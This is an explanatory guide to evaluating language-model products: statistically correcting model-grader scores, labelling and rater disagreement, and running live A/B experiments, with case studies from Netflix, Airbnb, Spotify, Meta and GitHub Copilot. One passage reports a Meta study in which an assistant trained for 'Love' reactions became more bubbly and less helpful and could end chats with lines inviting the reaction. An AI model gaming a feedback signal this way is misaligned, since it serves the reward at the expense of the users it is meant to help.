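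Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, instead recommend Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a grader that ignores the output and 1 for a perfect grader, however common failures are. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks graders in the same order. In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable outputs, while another caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second grader had higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

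If a grader's error rates are the same for two versions, the difference it measures between them is J times the true difference. The shop's grader has a J of 0.85, so a true gain of 4 points would appear as 3.4.

Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. That makes sense for comparing versions, but less so for a grader that decides which replies customers see. Passing a false promise of a refund probably costs the shop more than sending a good reply to a person for review, so the team should look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

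### Correcting the pass rate

The replies that a grader passes include good replies that it judged correctly and bad ones that it missed. If θ is the true share of good replies, then:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the shop's grader passes 80% of 2,000 new replies, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 88%. The observed rate is too low because most replies are good, so the grader wrongly fails many more than it wrongly passes. If fewer than a third of the replies were good, the same grader's pass rate would be too high.

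Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The formula can give impossible answers. If the shop's grader passed 92% of replies, the corrected rate would be 102%. This may be due to chance, or the grader may make different mistakes on the new replies than it made on the labelled ones.

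### How many labels are enough

The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the team has estimated sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of newly graded replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled good and bad replies:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

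For the shop, this gives a 95% interval of about 83% to 93%, or 4.8 points either side of the estimate. An interval based only on the observed rate would run from 78% to 82% and exclude the corrected rate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 200 good replies used to estimate sensitivity. Even if the grader judged an unlimited number of new replies, the margin would only shrink from 4.8 points to 4.4. Labelling 255 good replies and 45 bad ones, instead of 200 and 100, would reduce it by about as much.

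A team with human labels could also ignore the grader. If people labelled 300 randomly chosen replies and passed 264, the pass rate would be 88% with a margin of 3.7 points. The corrected rate would be less precise, with a margin of 4.4 points from the same 300 labels. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven graders they tested there, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected rate to be more precise than the rate from human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

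It is better to combine the two sources. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the human pass rate and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts. In a later version called PPI++, the estimate is:

human pass rate on labelled replies + λ × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled replies − grader's pass rate on labelled replies)

Suppose the grader passes 81% of the 300 labelled replies and 80% of the other 2,000. The labelled replies seem to be slightly better than the rest, so the estimate should fall a little. The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.48. The estimate is therefore 88% − 0.48 × 1 point, or about 87.5%, with a margin of 2.8 points. The team would need about 500 human labels to get that margin without the grader. With a poor grader, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely almost entirely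 on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula for pass-or-fail labels. But prediction-powered inference requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of the traffic being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula still works when the share of good replies changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a team that labels a fresh random sample for each evaluation, while a team that reuses an older or deliberately balanced set needs the correction formula.

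### When the grader's errors differ between versions

A grader may be less accurate on one version of a product than on another, for example because it prefers a certain style. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through an example with a support assistant. The new version is truly better by 2 points, but the grader is slightly more likely to reject its good replies.

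| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good replies | 63% | 65% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 87% |
| Grader's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

If sensitivity had been equal, the true gain would have appeared as 1.7 points. The 3-point loss of sensitivity applies to the 65% of replies that are good, so it takes away 1.95 points and leaves an apparent loss of 0.25 points. More test cases would not remove this error.

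If the team knew only that sensitivity and specificity each differed by at most 3 points between the versions, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Schultzberg proposes labelling outputs from both versions and estimating the error rates separately. By the usual sample-size formula, a team would need nearly 1,800 labelled good replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87%. Few teams will label that many, so most should be wary of small gains or losses when a change affects the style of the replies.

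Correcting both versions' scores with the same grader error rates can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

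This is an extreme case, because the grader's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. But the shared correction also failed on maths questions, where the grader was better and the two models were nearly tied. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between the models.

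### Criteria that change during labelling

These corrections assume that the human labels are right and that the labellers knew from the start what they were looking for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) found that people often work out their criteria as they label. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a prompt's outputs and writes several possible checks for each one, either in code or as prompts for a model grader. While the tool works, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then picks the check that best matches those marks.

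Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The default task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. The researchers call these changes criteria drift.

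The rule about hashtags caused a different problem. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike extracted, while another wanted it extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hash sign. This check matched the second participant's marks but not the first's. More labels would not have helped, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading of the criterion. A third participant admitted marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

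The study was small, and participants had little time to settle on their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have been enough, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. Their argument seems plausible for a criterion such as "helpful", but less so for "refunds the right amount".

The shop's team should use a first batch of labels to write the rubric, relabel that batch under the finished version, and then create the held-out labels. If the team later decides that "three to five working days" is a clear enough date for a refund, it needs to recheck every label that depended on the old rule. Otherwise, the grader will seem to make mistakes when it correctly applies the new rule.

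### When people disagree

Even with a fixed rubric, people give different labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an output can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters disagreed in three sets of ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people rated how well 400 messages described code changes, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and for 45% the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

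Researchers often combine such ratings into one label, for example the median, and then compare the grader's agreement with that label to the agreement between individual people. This favours the grader, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. On 124 code samples rated for readability, Mistral Large's agreement with the median was 0.28 and agreement among the human raters was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other raters, human agreement rose to 0.40.

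They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Across all items, each model agreed with the combined label significantly less than a person did, on every criterion in all three sets. The researchers reused prompts from earlier studies, so prompts written for these models might have done better. The criteria were also more subjective than most refund rules.

Mistakes in the human labels matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are bad and that a labeller gets 2% of the good replies and 2% of the bad ones wrong. The labeller will mark 68 replies as bad, of which 19 are actually good. A perfect grader would pass those 19, so its measured specificity would be only 72%. Before blaming the grader, the shop should have a second person check the replies on which the grader and the labeller disagree, along with a sample of those on which they agree. If two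 careful people still disagree, the shop should clarify the policy or report those cases separately.

### Netflix's recommendation explanations

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix used model graders to assess short messages explaining why it recommends a title. A message might say that a film is a funny holiday romance, much like one the member has already watched. During its experiments, Netflix produced hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, far too many for people to check.

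Netflix's writing experts defined the criteria and wrote guidelines for the human raters and the graders. Three of the criteria were mandatory, though Netflix hasn't published them. The company started with about 900 labelled explanations, some written by experts to show known faults, some generated by a model to be borderline, and some taken from the real system. About 54% were failures, a much higher share than the system normally produced, because Netflix needed plenty of failures to measure specificity. For every failure, the rater also wrote the reason.

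Netflix tuned a separate rubric for each mandatory criterion. In each round, the grader judged the labelled examples, and another model revised the rubric to correct the grader's mistakes. Failing a bad explanation for the wrong reason also counted as a mistake. A third model detected these cases by comparing the grader's reasons with those given by humans, and it matched human raters on 98.6% of 300 such comparisons. When choosing the best rubric, Netflix gave specificity three times as much weight as either sensitivity or agreement on reasons, because a bad explanation could damage members' trust.

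The researchers compared this method with one that used only the verdicts, on eight different splits of the data. Using the reasons improved specificity more on two of the three criteria, although on one of those the grader also rejected more good explanations. On the other, tuning on verdicts alone lowered specificity in every round, so that method kept roughly the original rubric. On the third criterion, the original rubric was already close to the best possible, and the two methods did about equally well.

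The reasons also mattered because Netflix used the graders as a live filter. If an explanation failed, the system sent the grader's reason back to the writing model and prompted it to revise. It dropped any explanation that still failed after three retries. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed. In a test of four writing models, retries beyond the third or fourth helped little, and the weakest model's pass rate was still below 50% after 12.

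Retries also give bad explanations more chances to pass. If a grader with 95% specificity graded four bad drafts in a row and its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one of them about 19% of the time. Netflix could detect this because people relabelled about 300 explanations every week, including ones that had passed at once, ones that had passed after revision and ones that the system had dropped. The sample favoured newer titles, where the graders were most likely to make mistakes.

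At least three people rated each explanation, and Netflix used the majority verdict as the correct one. It then scored the grader and each rater against that verdict. An alert would go off if the grader scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. The comparison favours the raters, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority and the grader's doesn't. But the allowed gap widens when raters disagree more, so the check could miss a real decline. No alert went off during the live experiment, so Netflix hasn't yet tested its automatic retuning in live use.

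In the weekly reading, the experts also found problems that did not show up in the agreement scores. Two stand-up specials could share the same tags but come from very different cultural contexts, which made them a poor comparison. Other explanations met every mandatory criterion but were still confusing. When a problem recurred, the experts revised the guidelines and retuned the graders, so Netflix's criteria also changed as people saw more outputs.

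The live experiment ran for five weeks on the mobile app, with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations shifted their viewing towards titles they hadn't watched before by a relative 0.2%, compared with members who saw none. Sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both results were statistically significant, and Netflix considers effects of this size meaningful for a single feature.

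The experiment compared showing explanations with showing none, so it doesn't establish whether higher-graded explanations cause larger gains, or whether the filter contributed to the gains at all. To find out, Netflix would have to compare filtered explanations with unfiltered ones, which would mean showing some members explanations that its graders had rejected.

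## How do live experiments on language-model features work?

Unlike monitoring, a live experiment can separate the effect of a new prompt from a change in the mix of tickets. It runs the old and new prompts over the same period and assigns customers to them at random. Each group then has about the same share of angry customers, kettle buyers and people with simple questions, and the groups are also similar in ways nobody has thought to measure. Any difference in results between the groups therefore comes from the prompt or from chance, and the team can calculate how large a difference chance would usually produce.

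### A test of a new prompt

The shop's current assistant often asks customers for details that it could find in the order record, such as the delivery date. A new prompt tells it to look them up first. The team hypothesizes that the assistant will resolve more tickets if customers have less to do. The example and its numbers are invented.

The team chooses one primary outcome, the measure it will use to judge whether the change worked. Here it is the share of customers whose first ticket the assistant resolves. A ticket counts as resolved if no employee takes over and the customer doesn't write about the same order again within seven days. The current rate is 60%.

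The application assigns each customer to a group by combining the customer's ID with the experiment's name and passing the result through a hash function. The function returns a number that is effectively random but always the same for that customer and experiment. The number determines the group, so a returning customer gets the same version. If the shop assigned individual messages instead, a conversation could switch prompts halfway through, and nobody could tell which prompt had resolved the ticket. *PageLLM* (2025) reports a 0.44% sales gain in a test on more than 10 million users of a shopping site. That test also assigned versions by user ID, to keep them from affecting each other's results.

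Assigning versions by conversation is a compromise. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, did this in experiments on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, so the same person could use several versions. That suits a rating given straight after a task, but it would not suit the shop's outcome, since a customer may start a second conversation only because the first one failed.

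The team also chooses refund spending per customer, reply time and complaints as guardrail metrics, which the change isn't meant to improve but must not make worse. For example, an assistant could resolve more tickets by refunding everyone, which would show up as higher refund spending. For each guardrail, the team sets the largest harm it would accept, such as a 5% rise in refund spending, and requires the whole confidence interval for the effect to stay below that limit. If the team required only that there be no statistically significant increase, a harmful change could pass because the test was too small to detect the harm.

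### How many customers, and for how long

A common rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the current rate and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups.

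To detect a rise from 60% to 62%, the shop needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.02², or about 9,600 customers per group. To detect a rise to 61%, it needs about 38,400, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. These numbers are much larger than those for test sets, partly because the team is looking for smaller effects and partly because each customer gets only one version, so the team can't compare both versions on the same customer.

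If 1,000 new customers write in each day, the larger effect takes about 20 days to detect and the smaller one takes 77. The team should round up to whole weeks, since weekend customers may bring different problems, and then wait another seven days for the last customers' outcomes. It decides to enrol customers for three weeks, which is long enough to detect the larger effect, and then wait one more week.

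### From group sizes to a decision

Before looking at outcomes, the team checks the group sizes. With 21,000 customers and an even split, each group should have about 10,500, with a standard deviation of 72. A split of 10,540 to 10,460 is normal. A split of 10,800 to 10,200 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments, so it would almost certainly mean a fault. For example, if the software records customers only after the first reply and one version is slow, more of that version's customers might leave before they are recorded. Those who remained would be unusually patient, making the comparison unfair. The team would have to fix the fault and run the test again.

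Suppose the group sizes are fine, and the assistant resolves the first ticket for 6,276 of 10,460 customers (60.0%) with the old prompt and 6,514 of 10,540 (61.8%) with the new one. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.1. The team counts everyone it assigned, including customers who gave up early, because the new prompt may have caused them to give up. It also counts customers rather than tickets, because tickets from the same person aren't independent.

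Refund spending rose by 1%, with an interval from −2% to 4%, which is within the 5% limit. The extra lookups raised the cost of model calls from 4 cents to 5 cents per customer. For every 100 customers, the team spends an extra $1 and resolves 1.8 more tickets. That is about 56 cents per additional resolved ticket, much less than an employee's time would cost. Reply times and complaints also stayed within their limits, so the team releases the new prompt.

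### Early results and many metrics

Checking the results every day and stopping when they become significant makes false positives more likely. If two versions are equally good and the team tests the difference after each of 20 equal batches of customers, it has about a 25% chance of finding a "significant" difference at some point, instead of 5%. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates real effects, because the team is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up.

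Airbnb's tests of a new support assistant show how far early estimates can be from later ones. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that with about 1,300 users per group, the share of users who solved their problem without human help was 5.1 percentage points higher with the new system. The interval ran from −2 to 12 points, and the paper rightly treats this early figure as only a hint. Over the full test, with about 139,000 sessions per group, the gain was about 1.8 points. The early analysis counts users and the later one counts sessions, but the later estimate is well within the early interval. Judging by the width of that interval, the company would have needed about 30 times as many users to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 1.8 points.

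A team that wants to check results early can plan a few checks with stricter thresholds. It can also use anytime-valid inference, which produces intervals that stay reliable however often the team checks. In *From More to Better* (2026), Chou, Schultzberg and other experimenters from companies including Netflix, Spotify, OpenAI and Anthropic recommend these methods for catching unexpected harm. The intervals are wider than a single planned analysis would give.

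Testing many metrics causes the same problem. If a change has no effect on 20 independent metrics, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This is why the shop named its primary outcome in advance. Surprising results elsewhere, such as a large gain among customers in one city, are ideas to check in another test.

AI tools could worsen this problem by making unplanned comparisons nearly effortless. Meta has built an agent to help its staff retrieve and diagnose experimental results. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the agent doesn't replace the fixed statistical software underneath, and that people still decide whether to launch.

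False findings are a serious problem because most ideas fail. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026), only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead to a positive result that ships. The company learns something from around 64% of its tests, for example by ruling out an idea.

Suppose a company tests 100 changes, 10 of which help. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the company would find eight of them. About two of the 90 changes that do nothing would also look like improvements by chance, so roughly a fifth of the apparent successes would be false. If the company instead checked each test 20 times and stopped at the first significant result, about 11 useless changes would look like improvements, and the false successes would outnumber the real ones.

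Spotify also reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary metrics such as crash rates, session length and retention, and that no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The figures cover experiments across the company, not just those on language models. Some of the rollbacks were probably false alarms, since with many metrics to watch, one will sometimes worsen by chance. Even so, a change can easily do what its makers intended and harm something else.

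### Quality, delay and cost change together

A larger model or a longer chain of steps may improve an answer, but it usually makes users wait longer and costs more. An experiment measures the combined effect on users.

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a month-long test on an assistant that recommends homes. In one group, a language model reordered the listings before users saw them. Clicks rose by a relative 5.3%, but replies took an average of 4.2 seconds longer and inference costs rose by about 7%. The paper concludes that the gains outweighed the delay and expense. Without the delay, the new order may have raised clicks by more than 5.3%. To find out, the company would need a third group that got the old order after an artificial delay, but few companies would want to make customers wait on purpose.

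Airbnb's old system used one model to choose an action and write the reply. The new one split these jobs between two models, and Airbnb changed the prompts, training and serving software at the same time. Quality improved, and for English speakers the time within which 90% of replies arrived fell from 9.4 seconds to 7.3. Because several things changed at once, Zhao and colleagues credit the split only with the improvements they measured by running both systems on identical requests, not with the whole online gain.

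### Ratings, message counts and silence

Few users rate an answer, and those who do may not be typical. Anthropic warns that users who give feedback tend to report severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. In the OpenHands experiments, which covered 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, users rated only about 5% of interactions, and those who gave ratings tended to send more messages.

To get more information from these few ratings, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ones. They combined the real and predicted ratings using prediction-powered inference, the method for combining human labels with a grader's verdicts. This narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40% on average.

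A 40% reduction is surprisingly large, because it would need a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and real ratings, and the best predictors reached only about 0.3. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.3 should narrow an interval by about 4%. One possible explanation is that the predictor was trained on some of the same ratings, which would make its predictions look better than they were. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, so it can't fully correct for users' choice of whether to rate.

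Ratings can also rise without the product becoming more helpful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested three versions of its assistant, two of which it had trained partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Users gave these reactions to about 0.1% of messages. The version with the strongest training received 28% more, or about 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages. Its tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness score fell in offline tests. Strong training of this kind could also lead a model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which invite the reaction without helping the user.

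Message counts are even harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues note that a long session with a coding assistant may mean the user is delighted or frustrated. In a sample of low-rated OpenHands sessions, users kept sending messages while the agent repeatedly failed. But when the agent ran on GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, users sent 32% fewer messages, and the researchers took this as a sign that people were giving up. Their reading is plausible because ratings and code submissions also fell, but message counts could also fall because the agent finished sooner.

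When a customer stops replying, it can also be unclear whether the product helped. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, report tests at T-Tech with about 15,000 customers per group. The system handled 45% of sessions without an operator, and operators' active time per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139. But a session also counted as automated if the system was waiting for a customer who didn't reply before a time limit. Presumably some of those customers had got what they needed and others had given up. T-Tech partly guarded against this by having operators grade how correctly cases had been resolved, without knowing which system had handled them, and the grades showed no significant difference between systems.

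The shop's definition of a resolved ticket has the same weakness, since a customer who gives up also doesn't write again. The team could contact a random sample of silent customers, or check whether each one received the refund or answer they asked for.

A metric may also measure what the assistant says instead of what happens to the user. In Airbnb's early test, the share of replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the share of users who reached a person fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%. A team that tracked only the offers might have expected a large saving in staff time.

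### Slow outcomes, new models and changing habits

Some outcomes take weeks to appear. For example, a customer may dispute a card payment a month after the assistant wrongly refused a refund. Meta's experiments on its assistant need seven days to measure engagement. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares the seven-day readings with readings after three days. In 87.8% of 286 comparisons between versions, both readings led to the same conclusion (better, worse or unclear). No result that was significant at both points changed direction. Three days may therefore be enough to tell whether a version raises or lowers engagement, but this doesn't show that three-day results predict whether users will still be using the assistant in six months.

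A model provider may also change its model during a test. If both groups use that model, the comparison is still fair at any moment, but the final result averages the prompt's effect on the old model with its effect on the new one. If the groups use different models and only one changes, the team is no longer testing the product it started with. The team should keep the model version fixed where the provider allows this and record the version with every conversation. If the model changes anyway, the team should analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

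Users' behavior can also change over time. People may use a new tool eagerly at first and then lose interest, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this novelty effect can look like a lasting gain in a short study. Benefits can also grow as people learn to write better requests. To check for either pattern, the team can plot the effect against the number of days since each customer first used the new version.

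People may also find new uses for a product after a test ends. In an example from Chou and colleagues, developers use a coding agent for routine debugging during a two-week test, then start using it to move whole systems to new software after the release. If the test included a few such projects, the team could give them more weight in the analysis, but more data on debugging would not make up for having none. One partial remedy is a holdback, in which a small random share of users keep the old version for months after the release. It measures lasting effects, but those users go without any improvement until it ends.

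### Shadow runs, staged release, interleaving and adaptive allocation

An A/B test with fixed groups is one of several ways to use live traffic.

| Method | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | How would the new version respond to today's requests? | Users never react to its replies |
| Staged release | Does anything go badly wrong as more people use it? | Early stages miss small and rare harms |
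| A/B test | How much does the change affect what users do? | It needs many users and takes weeks |
| Interleaving | Which of two rankings do users prefer? | It doesn't measure longer-term effects |
| Adaptive allocation | Which of many versions should most users get while the test runs? | It learns slowly from delayed outcomes |

In a shadow run, both the old and new versions process live requests, but users see only the old version's replies. The team can then compare the two outputs for each request. In Airbnb's shadow run on about 1,000 turns, the old system referred to invented actions in 2.1% of cases and the new one in none, but the new system's style was worse. Shadow runs work best for single replies, because the customer's next message responds to what the old version wrote. The shop would have to disconnect the new version's refund tool, or customers might receive two refunds.

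A staged release gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, and so on, and can be reversed quickly. Airbnb expanded its system by region and language. Before one expansion, a development version passed the correctness checks but failed an internal risk check, so the company stopped it there. Early stages can miss rare failures. If none of the first 1,000 customers experiences a particular failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of customers).

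Interleaving comes from research on search engines. The software mixes results from two rankings into one list and counts which ranking's results attract more clicks. Each user compares both versions, so the method usually needs far fewer users than an A/B test. The property company could have used it to compare the two orders of listings, but every user would have waited for the language model, so the test would not have measured the effect of the delay. The method doesn't suit a refund conversation, because two assistants can't sensibly take turns in one chat.

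Adaptive allocation moves users towards the versions that are doing best so far. It suits cases with many candidates and quick results, such as ads that a model can produce by the hundred. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes field experiments in which AI-refined ads were concentrated among the best performers. The paper reports engagement but not later purchases, which were noisier and slower to arrive. An allocation rule based on clicks may therefore favour an ad that gets clicks but no purchases. Adaptive allocation also makes it harder to estimate the size of an effect, because a version that starts badly by chance gets fewer users, which leaves less data to correct the early result. For the shop's two prompts and seven-day outcome, equal groups are simpler and probably better.

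### Grading live conversations

The shop can also monitor the assistant by running its policy grader on real conversations. It might grade a random 500 each day and look for a fall in the pass rate. If the usual rate is 80%, a difference of up to 5 points between two days could easily be due to chance. A lasting fall may come from the assistant, a new mix of tickets or an update to the grader by its provider. Regrading the same old conversations each week would show whether the grader has changed.

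Within an experiment, the team grades random samples from both groups. Because the shop assigned customers at random, the difference in true quality between the groups is an effect of the prompt. The grades can help explain the main result. Anthropic considers explaining results a weak point of A/B tests unless the team can review the transcripts. If the new prompt resolves more tickets and the grader finds fewer unnecessary requests for information, that supports the team's hypothesis, though it doesn't prove that the shorter exchanges caused the gain. If the grader scores the new version higher but customers do no better, the scores may reflect something that doesn't matter to customers. Spotify recommends comparing grades with customer results after each experiment and using large gaps to improve the grader. Vendors have begun to offer tools for live comparisons, and InfoQ's *Datadog Brings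 Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog has added one for agents.

The samples must include short and abandoned conversations. If the shop graded only completed ones, a version that drove away the most difficult customers would look better. Grading also needs large samples. With 1,000 conversations per group and a pass rate of 80%, the smallest detectable difference under the sample-size rule is about 5 percentage points. Because the shop's grader makes true differences look about 15% smaller, the true difference would have to be about 6 points. If the grader's error rates differed between the two versions, that could still hide a real difference or create a false one.

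## How did one product team combine the methods?

Microsoft combined code checks, model graders, internal trials and live experiments when it replaced the models behind GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 candidates that reached live experiments, many of which Microsoft rejected.

### Three models into one

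Copilot is a coding assistant whose inline suggestions appear in the VS Code editor while a programmer types. A suggestion can complete the code at the cursor, change code a few lines away, or change a distant part of the program. The programmer can accept, dismiss or ignore it. According to VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026), the feature handled more than 61 billion model requests in 90 days.

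The editor used to have a separate model for each kind of suggestion, and it always tried completion first. If a programmer typed "class Fa" in a program about feeding penguins, the completion model could only add to those letters, so it suggested "FastingPenguin". A combined model could replace "Fa" with "Fish". The old system also needed up to four model calls in a row for one suggestion.

Microsoft merged the models in two phases, first combining those for nearby and distant edits, then adding completion. The main aim was to keep the suggestions as good as before while reducing delay and complexity, so the experiments mostly had to detect harm.

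### From 19 cases to live users

The team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 100 training steps. The two phases took 208 runs of reinforcement learning (training on rewards), which produced far too many checkpoints to test in live experiments. So the team started with the tests that needed the fewest resources and dropped weak checkpoints at each stage. It used five offline benchmarks.

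| Benchmark | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative Must-Haves | 19 cases based on faults found in internal use | Whether known faults have returned |
| Simulation Tests | Replayed editing sessions with suggestions scored by people | Whether the model makes good suggestions and avoids unwanted ones |
| Augmented HumanEval | Programs with some code removed | Whether the completed program passes its tests |
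| Output View Kind | Recorded editing situations | How often the model makes a suggestion, and of what kind |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation (POE) | Recorded reactions to earlier suggestions | Whether programmers would probably want the new suggestions |

The team first tested checkpoints on the 19 cases. For each case, a model grader compared the checkpoint's response with good and bad examples and gave a pass or a fail. If the checkpoint at step 400 did well, the team might also test nearby checkpoints at intervals of ten steps. The best checkpoints went on to the four larger benchmarks, then to internal use and human evaluation studies, and finally to live experiments. If no checkpoint passed a stage, the team went back to change the data, the training or the editor.

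Nineteen cases are too few to measure quality precisely. In the two training runs that produced the released models, checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 cases. A checkpoint with an independent 90% chance of passing each case would pass all 19 about 14% of the time, so some perfect scores will be due to luck. But each run had a stretch of neighbouring checkpoints that passed at least 18 cases, which suggests that the chosen checkpoints did not score well by luck alone.

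POE comes closest to simulating a live experiment. It uses recorded situations in which an earlier model responded, split equally among acceptances, rejections and cases with no edit. The new model receives the same code, and a model grader judges its suggestion using the earlier suggestion and the recorded outcome. For example, if a programmer rejected a suggestion to rename a variable and the new model proposes the same rename, the grader should count that as a likely rejection, and it would have been better for the model to suggest nothing.

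The team therefore also checked when each candidate withheld a suggestion. The final first-phase model did so 2.23 times as often where programmers had rejected the earlier suggestion as where they had accepted it. Before reinforcement learning, the ratio was 1.59.

The main weakness of POE is that nobody has reacted to the new suggestion. The more it differs from the old one, the more the grade is a guess. The three groups are also equal in size, unlike in live traffic, so POE's acceptance rate is not a forecast of the live rate. The team used these recordings to tune its training grader too, which may have raised later POE scores.

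### How the live experiments worked

For each experiment, the team chose a small random share of VS Code's users and divided them equally between the candidate and the current production system. The experiments ran for five to 14 days, most for at least a week. None had suspiciously uneven group sizes.

The team compared 12 measures, including delay and the number of suggestions each user accepted, dismissed or ignored. It also counted how many accepted characters were still in the code 30 seconds and five minutes later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the team used this measure because optimising for acceptance rate alone can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. But the count of retained characters can rise just because suggestions get longer.

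A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail metric. The team also considered the width of the intervals and the reports from internal use. But Gong and colleagues give no numerical limit for acceptable harm, so the decision to release seems to have depended partly on judgement.

### The misplaced insertions

In the second of four rounds of first-phase experiments, two candidate models met all the quantitative criteria. They did well enough on the four benchmarks then in use, and their live results showed no significant harm. People at Microsoft who kept using them then found that the models made suggestions too often, duplicated code and inserted new lines in the wrong place.

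For example, a programmer might add a password field after the email field in one part of a program. The model would correctly suggest adding the same field elsewhere, but put it before the email field or one field too late.

The experiments probably missed this fault because it was too rare to change the averages noticeably. In the last experiment of the first phase, the 95% interval for accepted suggestions extended about 9 points either side of the estimate. If misplaced lines had spoiled 2% of suggestions, the effect would have been too small to detect. Some programmers may also have accepted a misplaced line and then moved it, which would count as an acceptance. But someone who uses the tool every day can notice the mistake after seeing it a few times.

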